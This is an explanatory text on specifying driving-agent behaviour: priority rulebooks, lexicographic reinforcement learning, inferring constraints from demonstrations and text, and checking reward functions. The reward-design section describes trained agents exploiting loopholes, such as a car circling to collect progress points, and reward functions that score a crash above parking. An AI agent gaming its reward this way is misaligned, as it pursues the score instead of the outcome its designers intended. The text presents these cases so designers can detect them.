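A lorry has stopped in the road, and the car behind it can pass only by crossing a solid line. British law would allow this if the road were clear, but suppose the country makes no exception for stationary vehicles. Three rules apply: the car should keep at least 1 m from the lorry in case someone steps out, stay on its own side of the line, and avoid delaying the trip. It can wait about ten minutes for the lorry to leave, pass close to it, or pass wide. None of these options causes a collision. The table gives each option's violation score for each rule.

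| Manoeuvre | Clearance missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 m | 10 min |
| Pass close | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 min |
| Pass wide | 0 m | 1.0 m | 0 min |

With a weighted sum, designers might set penalties of 10 points per metre of missing clearance, 5 per metre over the line and 1 per minute of delay. Waiting ten minutes then adds 10 points, passing close 7.5 and passing wide 5, so the car passes wide. If the lorry will leave in four minutes, waiting adds only 4 points, so the car waits. If the wait is ten minutes but the designers lower the clearance penalty to 4 points per metre, passing close adds 4.5 points and becomes the best choice, which the designers may not have intended.

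A strict priority order, also called a *lexicographic* order, compares manoeuvres on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words. Suppose clearance comes first, then the line, then delay. Waiting and passing wide are equal on clearance, but waiting ranks higher because it doesn't cross the line. The car therefore waits, even if the lorry has broken down and won't move until tomorrow. If delay ranks above the line instead, the car crosses the line even to save ten seconds.

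A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose keeping clearance outranks both staying inside the line and avoiding delay, but those two rules are not ranked against each other. Passing close is then worse than waiting or passing wide, because it leaves less clearance. Neither waiting nor passing wide ranks above the other, because waiting causes delay and passing wide crosses the line.

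### How a rulebook compares outcomes

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, introduced the idea at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. A rule $r$ gives every outcome $x$ a score $r(x)$, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the violation. An outcome here means the complete movements of the car and everyone around it. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

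$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

For every rule on which $x$ does worse, it must do better on a more important rule. Waiting causes more delay than passing close but leaves more clearance, which ranks higher, so waiting is the better outcome. Compared with passing wide, waiting does worse on delay and better only on the line rule, which doesn't outrank delay, so waiting doesn't rank above passing wide.

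The ranking of the rules is a *preorder*, which means that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C, and that two rules may be tied or unranked relative to each other. The ranking does not settle a conflict between tied rules, but the designers can still use weights within a level of the ranking, for instance by merging the tied rules into one weighted sum.

Censi and colleagues do not forbid any outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose. The scores must therefore measure how bad a violation is. The score for speeding is its duration, or its duration times the excess speed, and the score for colliding with people is the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

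Designers can refine a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging tied rules or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an existing strict preference. They tried two refinements on a case much like the lorry example, using the planner for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe test cars. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary.

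Sometimes designers have to split a rule before they can rank it. The aircraft in the first section, in a 60-degree dive at 1,700 feet, can pull 4 g and end up about 50 feet below the legal floor, or pull nearly 5 g and exceed its load limit. Ranking the load limit above altitude seems right here. But close to the ground, the same ranking would make the aircraft crash to avoid overloading its wings. The designers need two altitude rules, one against hitting the ground, which outranks the load limit, and one against going below the legal floor, which the load limit outranks.

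### Training an agent on an order

A planner can compare complete paths, but a learning agent has to choose its next action from uncertain predictions. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate prediction of the return for each objective. The agent then chooses in stages:

1. Keep the actions whose predicted return on the top objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
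2. Among those, keep the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the next objective.
3. Continue to the last objective and pick any action that remains.

Suppose the agent predicts 0.010 future collisions if it waits, 0.012 if it passes wide and 0.030 if it passes close. With almost no tolerance, it waits. With a tolerance of 0.005, waiting and passing wide both remain options after the first stage, and the agent chooses between them using the next objective.

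For problems with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that is optimal under the ranking, provided the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Designers usually cannot know this difference in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the final policy loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the top objective. With $\tau = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.5 collisions, so a tolerance that looks negligible for one decision can add up to a large risk over a trip.

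Another version adjusts the policy directly with Lagrange multipliers. It requires each higher-ranked objective to stay near the level that training has already reached, so designers don't have to set a threshold as they would in a constrained Markov decision process. This suits tasks in which the agent should be as safe as possible but nobody knows what level of safety is achievable.

The experiments by Skalse and colleagues gave mixed results. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the safest of their algorithms never earned any reward. In a simulated intersection with dense traffic, all the algorithms, including the constrained ones, collided about as often as a random agent but still learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. For a car, this seems the wrong way to fail, since an agent that has not learned to avoid collisions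 should not make progress through an intersection.

Another approach is to define "good enough" for each objective. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a *threshold*, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a *slack*, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. With a threshold, the agent treats all values beyond it as equal:

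$$\hat{v}_i = \min(v_i, \tau_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the value of objective $i$ and $\tau_i$ is now its threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied this family of methods to city driving. The usual learning rule loses its guarantees, however, because the best action depends on how much of the 30 minutes is left, just as it depended on the remaining fuel in the previous section. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly, improving the most important objective that is still below its threshold while protecting those above it.

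They also point out that ordinary constrained algorithms can handle a ranking. The designers train with only the top constraint, then add the others one at a time in order of priority until the agent can no longer meet them all. With $K$ objectives, this takes up to $K$ training runs. Computing a wide range of trade-offs first and then selecting by priority is less practical because, according to *LPPG-RL* (2025), it requires a dense and accurate sample of the trade-offs, which takes much more computation as objectives are added.

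Planners can have trouble with rankings too, even with a model of how the car moves. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) combines the rules of a fully ranked rulebook into one adjustable score, and compares optimising that score with optimising the rules one after another. The combined score led to better results under the ranking in 13 of 15 variants of a scene in which another car cuts in.

### A ranked agent at intersections

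*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, March 2026) builds a ranking into both the training and the decisions of a driving agent. The ranking puts safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) first, followed by risk (keeping clear of others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent takes a camera image and a laser scan as input and chooses a target speed and a sideways position, which a conventional planner turns into a path.

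For each objective and action, the network predicts the whole distribution of returns. To compare actions, the method finds the best value among them at each point of the distribution and measures how far each action falls short on average. Suppose braking has a safety return of −1 in a bad outcome and 0 in a good one, while accelerating has −4 and 0. The best values are −1 and 0, so braking falls short by 0 and accelerating by 1.5 (leaving aside a rescaling step). If two actions differ by no more than a tolerance, they tie and the method compares them on the next objective. During training, the predictions for each objective are based only on actions that have survived the comparison up to that level.

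Abouelazm and colleagues trained the agents at intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them at three intersections not used in training. Each result is the average of three training runs, each tested three times. Traffic density is the number of active vehicles divided by the maximum the simulation allows.

| Agent | Collisions at density 0.5 / 0.75 / 1.0 | Successful trips at the same densities |
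|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 25% / 47% / 54% | 74% / 51% / 43% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 27% / 45% / 49% | 70% / 53% / 50% |
| Ranking in decisions only | 14% / 28% / 34% | 82% / 65% / 61% |
| Ranking in training and decisions | 18% / 31% / 35% | 82% / 68% / 64% |
| Same, with risk and lane keeping unranked | 16% / 34% / 34% | 80% / 63% / 64% |

Ranking clearly beat the weighted sum, and the larger network shows that extra capacity does not explain the gain. But the benefit depended on the tolerance, which is 0.2 in the table. At 0.4, the agent that used ranking in both training and decisions collided in 51% of trips in the densest traffic, hardly better than the weighted sum. Comparing actions only by their worst outcomes, using CVaR, also did badly, with collisions in 45% to 74% of trips.

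Abouelazm and colleagues call the agent that used the ranking in both training and decisions their best. By their own hierarchy, the agent that used it only in decisions did slightly better, with fewer collisions at every traffic density, even when trips that left the road are counted as well. The differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the benefit of ranking during training is uncertain. Even the better agents crashed in about a third of trips in dense traffic, and ranking safety first does not help when an agent cannot predict which action is safe.

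### Rule groups and changing priorities

Ranking every pair of rules becomes impractical when there are many. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, February 2026) collects 19 driving rules and reports more than $10^{35}$ possible orders for them. It sorts the rules into seven groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, precautionary measures, social interpretability (behaving predictably for others), progress and passenger comfort. Seven groups have only 5,040 strict orders, and designers can move a whole group at once.

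The right order depends on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may outrank obeying traffic rules, so that it can drive against traffic. At a busy intersection, predictability matters more because hesitation confuses other drivers. Rules on keeping a safe distance should rank higher for a car with weak brakes.

Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human judgements of pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The ranking matched the human judgements in 80.9% of cases, compared with 82.3% for a machine-learning model trained on such judgements. Individual annotators typically agreed with the overall verdict about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The test left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so it did not cover conflicts such as the one behind the lorry, where progress competes with a traffic rule.

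When an algorithm chose a separate order for each scene, agreement rose to between 85% and 86%. The algorithm seems to have chosen the orders using the same judgements it was scored against, in which case agreement was bound to rise. One change is still informative. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the standard order made it swerve away, because the rule measured distance and ignored who had reduced it. People preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

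The benchmark also tests driving agents in 200 common scenes and 27 based on collision reports from California. It gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. With four ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict order if it counts only whether each rule is broken. It no longer does so once the size of a violation counts, because a ten-minute violation at a weight of 1 then adds 10 to the sum, while a one-metre violation at a weight of 8 adds 8.

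On this scale, 0 means no violations and 1 means the agent broke every rule. In common scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.161, worse than the 0.124 of a simple rule-based driver. It did better in near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, scoring 0.252 while the rule-based driver scored 0.470. Both agents broke at least one rule in most runs, but counting those runs treats a minor breach and a collision alike, so the weighted score is more useful.

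### Tiny gains at the top

The main objection to a strict order is that the smallest gain on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that an agent may stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. The usual remedy is to ignore differences within a set tolerance, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose three routes have collision risks of 1, 4 and 7 in a million and take 30, 25 and 20 minutes, and the designers ignore risk differences of up to 4 in a million. The 25-minute route beats the 30-minute one on time, and the 20-minute route beats the 25-minute one on time, but the 30-minute route beats the 20-minute one on risk.

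Choosing in stages avoids the circle, but removing a losing route can change the winner. The two safer routes survive the first stage, and the 25-minute one wins because it is faster. If roadworks close the 30-minute route, the 20-minute route falls within the tolerance of the safest remaining route and wins instead, although neither route has changed.

A fixed threshold avoids both problems. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each score by the amount of risk above a threshold:

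$$e_i = \max(0,\; q_i - d_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the risk of breaking rule $i$, measured for instance by an average or by CVaR, and $d_i$ is the threshold. The paper proves that the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle. With a threshold of 5 in a million, the 25-minute route wins whether or not the 30-minute route is open.

A threshold also makes the case of the lorry easier to handle. If the rule against delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line but counts only delays longer than three minutes, the car waits for a lorry that will leave in two minutes and crosses the line to pass one that will stay for ten.

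Much of what the ranking was supposed to decide then depends on the thresholds. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them.

| Response | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Speed at impact if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
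| Brake gently | 1% | 13 m/s |
| Stop hard | 2% | No collision |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | No collision |

Braking makes people more likely to cross because they think the car is giving way. If the designers accept a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps going. If they accept only a lower probability, it stops or moves sideways, depending on how far they let it leave its lane. If they limit the worst possible impact speed, for example to 14 m/s, it brakes gently, even though a collision is then ten times as likely as if it kept going. Each of these four responses can be the best one under the same ranking, so it is hard to predict how a car will behave from a ranking published without its thresholds.

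### Unranked rules and who ranks them

A rulebook with gaps may leave several actions open, but the car must take one. Abouelazm and colleagues' agent picks at random from the actions that remain. Behind the lorry, an agent that chose afresh between waiting and passing at every time step could start to cross the line and then stop halfway. Designers should therefore close the gaps that matter before training. Any rulebook can be refined into a complete order without contradicting it, and the best policy under the complete order is also optimal under the original, a result used in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026).

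Gaps in a ranking are also useful because they let a regulator fix some priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for ships. A vessel may have to hold its course for a ship overtaking it and, at the same time, turn to starboard for one crossing its path. The international collision regulations rank avoiding a collision above both duties but do not specify which of the two takes priority.

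In a system by Lercher and colleagues, the regulator ranks general concerns, and software derives each vessel's priorities for each encounter. An operator may add private goals or rank what the law leaves open. They prove that such additions can only remove solutions from the legal set. With a weighted sum, changing a single weight could alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to audit. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, Lercher and colleagues could trace every broken rule either to a conflict with a rule of higher or unranked priority or to the lack of any available manoeuvre that could satisfy it.

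Someone still has to decide which rules rank highest. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles 12 m ahead, one driving the wrong way in its lane and one in the opposite lane. It cannot avoid hitting one of them. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits at a lower speed. If avoiding at-fault collisions ranks above avoiding other collisions, it stays in its lane and hits at a higher speed. That ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but may increase the danger to the people in both vehicles.

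Censi and colleagues conclude that priorities on safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups. A regulator could plausibly debate the order of a dozen groups, whereas Lercher and colleagues consider it a significant burden to put all legal requirements in a complete order.

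Regulators also need to check which conflicts their rules leave unresolved. If the law does not rank the ban on crossing a solid line against avoiding delay, each manufacturer decides how many minutes its cars wait before they cross. The regulator should set that time, because it determines when a car may break traffic law.

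## Estimating unwritten constraints from demonstrations and text

A careful driver gives a wobbling cyclist extra room and slows down on a crowded road. Traffic codes rarely specify how much room to leave or how much to slow down, so designers often have no figure to put into a formal rule. They can instead try to estimate these limits from recordings of how people drive.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is the main method for this. Ordinary constrained training starts from a reward and constraints and finds a policy. The inverse method starts from a reward and the behaviour of experts, and finds the constraints:

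1. Assume a reward, such as progress towards the destination.
2. Train an agent on that reward alone. It might pass cyclists at 50 cm, because steering around them takes time.
3. Find behaviour that earns the agent a high reward but that the experts avoid.
4. Attribute the avoidance to a constraint, and assign a cost to that behaviour.
5. Retrain the agent under the constraint, and repeat from step 3 until it behaves like the experts.

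### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the fourth step into a calculation. They assume that experts usually, but not always, choose paths with a high return. Under a set of constraints $C$, a path $\xi$ with return $R(\xi)$ has the probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ allows } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

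where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed paths. Forbidding a path makes $Z(C)$ smaller and every remaining path more likely. The constraints that best explain the demonstrations are therefore the ones that rule out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration:

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C}\; P(\text{paths that } C \text{ forbids}) \quad \text{subject to } C \text{ forbidding no demonstration}$$

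Suppose a robot can cross a grid by four routes, each through a different cell, and loses one point per step. In ten demonstrations, experts always go through cell C.

| Route through | Steps | Probability, no constraint | A forbidden | A and B forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 24% | 72% | 0% |
| C | 6 | 9% | 27% | 95% |
| D | 9 | 0.4% | 1% | 5% |

Without constraints, the chance that all ten experts choose C is about 3 in 100 billion. The algorithm first forbids A, because doing so eliminates the most probability, and then B, which brings the chance to 62%. Forbidding D as well would raise it to 100%, but the gain per demonstration is below the cut-off that Scobee and Sastry used, so the algorithm stops. Cell D may contain a hole in the floor, but the demonstrations provide little evidence either way because hardly anyone would go through D even if it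 were safe.

The same thing happened in their test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found forbidden cells, a forbidden move and a forbidden type of terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move no one heading for the goal would make. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three free cells as blocked.

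Without a cut-off, the algorithm would forbid everything the experts did not do. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the real constraints but also more false ones. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to random outcomes and to experts who tolerate some risk.

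### Limits that experts keep on average

Some experts keep to a limit on average but not on every trip. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, estimate such limits, which they call soft because they bound the average total cost. Their method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection $\Pi$. Then it looks for a new cost function that makes even the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while the experts stay within the threshold $d$:

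$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } J_c(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \le d$$

The estimated constraint gradually rules out policies that earn more reward than the experts, until only the experts' behaviour is left. Gaurav and colleagues prove this for the case where the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the experts' return. Their neural-network version simplifies the second step of the method, so the guarantee no longer holds.

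### What demonstrations cannot settle

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. Unwritten constraints are usually not identifiable. For example, drivers may avoid a street because through traffic is banned, the surface is damaged or there is a school. More recordings of the same drivers on the same roads would not show which reason is correct. The reason matters at night, when the school is closed, because drivers would no longer need to avoid the street if the school were the only reason.

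The proof by Gaurav and colleagues includes an extreme case in which the cost function is a rescaled copy of the reward. The constraint then requires the agent to earn no more reward than the experts did, which accounts perfectly for the experts' behaviour but has nothing to do with safety.

Real driving data can also support different constraints. From the German motorway data in highD, Gaurav and colleagues inferred that a car travelling at 20 m/s should stay roughly 60 to 80 m behind the car ahead, measured between their centres. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) used the same dataset and inferred a minimum of about 19 m at any speed. The first figure comes from a limit on average cost and the second from a fixed boundary around observed behaviour, so both can fit the data, and designers cannot tell from the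 recordings alone which one to use.

An error in the assumed reward produces a false constraint. If the reward counts only journey time, but the recorded drivers travel at 110 km/h to save fuel, the algorithm infers a speed limit of 110 km/h. In the grid example, routes A and B might be steep rather than forbidden. The agent would then wrongly infer that they are forbidden and avoid them even in an emergency.

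Estimating the reward and the constraints together from demonstrations is difficult. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraints explain the same demonstrations. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that once a constraint limits what the experts do, their behaviour no longer determines their reward, even if we ignore differences that never affect the best policy. For example, a driver who always travels at exactly the speed limit gives no sign of how much faster they would like to go. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls the assumption of a known reward unrealistic because people's preferences usually mix several unknown aims.

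When experts break a rule in their demonstrations, the agent learns that the rule is optional. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot forbid a cell that even one expert walks through, however many others avoid it. Methods that estimate a limit on average cost tolerate some violations, but the estimated limit also allows the experts' bad habits. This is a serious problem for driving data, since more than a third of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked broke the safe-distance rule.

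### A test on motorway traffic

To measure how well these methods work, researchers have to know the true constraint, which nobody does for human drivers. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore set the constraint themselves in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simulator from 3,041 highD scenes and trained "expert" agents to stay below 40 m/s or at least 20 m from other cars. They then tested how well four inference methods could recover the limit from the experts' trips. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true limit in 100 test runs, and the reward they collected before any violation.

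| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred penalty added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier that separates experts from the agent | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Range of possible constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The method with the fewest violations produced a policy that drove too badly to be useful, and the others broke a simple numerical limit on a quarter to two fifths of trips. The experts were also more consistent than people are. In a separate test with a simulated running robot, Liu and colleagues added violations to 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and the policies' own violations rose significantly.

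Later methods are better but still have this problem. *DRIVE* (2025), which infers constraints from the inD recordings of German intersections, reports mean success rates between 69% and 90% across four methods. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, address the danger of letting an agent explore without constraints in step 2. They learn a model of the vehicle's motion from safe demonstrations alone and use it to compute small changes to the experts' paths that would have earned more reward. Because the experts didn't make these changes, the algorithm treats them as probably forbidden. In simulation, the resulting policies were safer than those of earlier methods that learn from stored data. The main method still assumes a known reward, so a wrong reward would still produce false constraints.

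### New tasks and new vehicles

A separate constraint is attractive partly because designers could learn it once and reuse it. Baert and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots, a simple "point" and a two-wheeled "car", which had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box. The table shows how the point robot performed on the goal task with constraints from different sources.

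| Constraints learned from | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car robot, goal task | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, pushing task | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Constraints from the other robot kept most of the reward but increased the cost by almost half. Constraints from the pushing task were so strict that the robot hardly reached any goals. When the point robot had to push a box, constraints from the goal task doubled its cost.

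In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) explain why changing the vehicle causes problems. Experts who never crash also never enter an irrecoverable state, so their demonstrations cannot distinguish the obstacle from the irrecoverable states around it. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers the set containing both. In a simulation with a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations, the inferred region was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one.

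Which states are irrecoverable depends on the car's brakes, tyres and steering. A car that needs 14 m to stop from 30 mph on a dry road needs 28 m on a wet road with half the grip. A constraint learned on the wet road makes the car too cautious on the dry one, but a constraint learned on the dry road still works for training on the wet road, because the agent can learn to brake early enough to stay out of the forbidden region. If the dry-road constraint were used on the wet road as a direct check on the car's current state, it would trigger 14 m too late.

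Qadri and colleagues also expect excessive caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one. That seems wrong if the two differ only in how hard they can steer and accelerate, since any state that traps the more agile vehicle also traps the sluggish one.

They suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the inferred constraints forbid. Work on rewards supports this idea. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that an inferred reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different ones. Their algorithm chooses the dynamics under which the next demonstration would be most informative, and so needs significantly fewer demonstrations. The transfer guarantee may not hold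 for constraints.

### Constraints in ordinary language

People can also state constraints in words. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced HazardWorld, a set of simulated grid and robot tasks with more than 3,000 constraints written by crowdworkers. Some limit how often the agent may enter a hazard, some set a minimum distance, and some depend on earlier events, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

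Yang and colleagues' system has two parts. An interpreter reads a sentence stating a constraint, observes the agent's surroundings, maps the forbidden cells and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. A policy network then uses this map to choose an action. Yang and colleagues tested the system on new sentences and with changed rewards. In the grid, for example, picking up a key earned 3 points in training but lost 3 in the test. The system earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations, though Yang and colleagues stress that the tasks were far from solved. The interpreter learned from a simulator that already contained a correct cost function for every training sentence, so the designers of a car would have to write those functions before training it.

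Large language models can skip that step by translating legal text directly into formal rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates German traffic law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. Using GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, it translated 72.9% of rules correctly. That figure is probably out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) instead translates traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios.

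Even a small error rate matters for a complete traffic code. Of the 200 or so rules in Censi and colleagues' estimate, about 54 would be wrong at 72.9% accuracy, and two at 99%. A program can detect faulty grammar in a formula, but a grammar check won't reveal that the exception for cut-ins is missing. Translated rules therefore need the same legal review and tests on recorded cases as hand-written ones, and the cases should include every exception.

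### When an inferred constraint is fit for use

Designers should treat an inferred constraint as a proposal until someone has reviewed it, which requires a form the reviewer can read. Baert and colleagues turn the experts' behaviour into a list of explicit conditions. Their motorway rules include a minimum speed of 20.7 m/s (74 km/h), which a car in a traffic jam would violate. Another rule pushes the car out of the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is nearly empty. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable, and it conflicts with the general duty in Germany to keep right. A reviewer can find both faults by reading the list, but might not notice them in a neural network until the car drove.

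For each rule, the reviewer should ask whether the experts kept away for another reason, such as saving fuel, and whether the recordings cover the weather, traffic and vehicles to which the rule will apply. People who know the task should answer these questions, ideally including some of the recorded experts, who can explain their reasons.

The designers should also measure how often the method fails. They can plant a known limit, as Liu and colleagues did, and count how often the trained policy breaks it. To check whether learned constraints transfer, they can follow *ILCL* (2025), which applies learned temporal-logic constraints in new, randomly generated environments and trains a new policy in each. If a constraint is meant for several vehicles, the designers should run this test on each one.

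An inferred constraint that passes can add caution to the written limits but should never relax them. If recordings show drivers leaving 1 m beside cyclists where the official guidance is 1.5 m, the limit should stay at 1.5 m. If careful drivers leave 2 m when a cyclist wobbles, road-safety specialists can decide whether that distance is right, and the designers can then write it into the specification. Until then, the inferred constraint is too unreliable to be the only protection against a collision, given violation rates like those on the simulated motorway.

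## Designing and checking the reward function

After the designers have moved some limits into constraints, the reward still has to rank trips by everything else: distance covered, travel time, energy use and, in many projects, whether the car crashes.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox outlines a sequence of steps but warns that the field has no established best practice. Designers start with the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure. For each outcome, they define an amount per time step that adds up to the right value for the whole trip. They then combine these amounts in a weighted sum and adjust the weights until ranking trips by score matches their own ranking.

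Many mistakes come from forgetting that rewards add up. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible. With a reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the travel time, so the fastest route scores highest. If the reward is instead +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent earns more by walking back and forth forever than by arriving, because it collects another +1 each time it steps back towards the goal.

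Adding a constant to every reward can cause a similar problem. Adding 1, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, rewards the agent for making the episode last longer. Multiplying every reward by ten, by contrast, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Even progress along the route is hard to score. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the route on average, so a reward for distance alone gives them the same score, though most passengers would prefer the second. On a 10 km trip, a reward of 5 points per kilometre plus 50 for arrival would give the first service an average of 25 points and the second 50.

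### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, which the table lists in a convenient order for a new project. They regard failing some checks as a definite flaw and failing others as a warning that calls for a closer look.

| Problem | What the designers do | A failure is a |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description | Write down the reward, termination rules, discount factor and time step, with reasons | Warning |
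| Missing outcome | List everything that matters about a trip and look for items that don't affect the score | Warning |
| Redundant outcome | Look for an outcome that two terms both measure | Warning |
| Unsafe shaping | Find terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result | Flaw |
| Wrong order | Score pairs of trips that everyone would rank the same way | Flaw |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally | Flaw |
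| Loophole | Look for odd behaviour in a trained policy and check whether the reward encourages it | Flaw |
| Trial-and-error design | Change the reward only to measure outcomes better, not to help an algorithm learn | Warning |

The first six checks can be done without training the agent. A redundant outcome is easy to miss. For example, if one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward counts damage to the agent's own car twice. The designers can split the collision term into one term for harm to people and one for damage to other property, and leave damage to the car to the repair term.

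Designers check for loopholes after a short trial run, because the check needs a trained policy. In a typical loophole, a car drives in circles to collect progress points. To confirm a loophole, the designers score the recorded trip, then score the same trip with only the odd behaviour removed. If the trip scores higher with the odd behaviour, the fault is in the reward function and more training won't help.

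### What the checks found in published work

In 2021, Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen of the papers clearly used *reward shaping*, which is extra reward that guides learning but does not measure a desired outcome. The shaping rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

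For the order check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to score both, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the car that crashed higher than the parked one. Knox's lecture illustrates this with a toy example in which a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for the crash, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0.

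A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still give a high score to a policy that is far too risky. Suppose arriving earns 10 points, parking 0 and crashing −50. The order is right, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten and arrives on the other nine averages 4 points, which is more than it would earn by parking.

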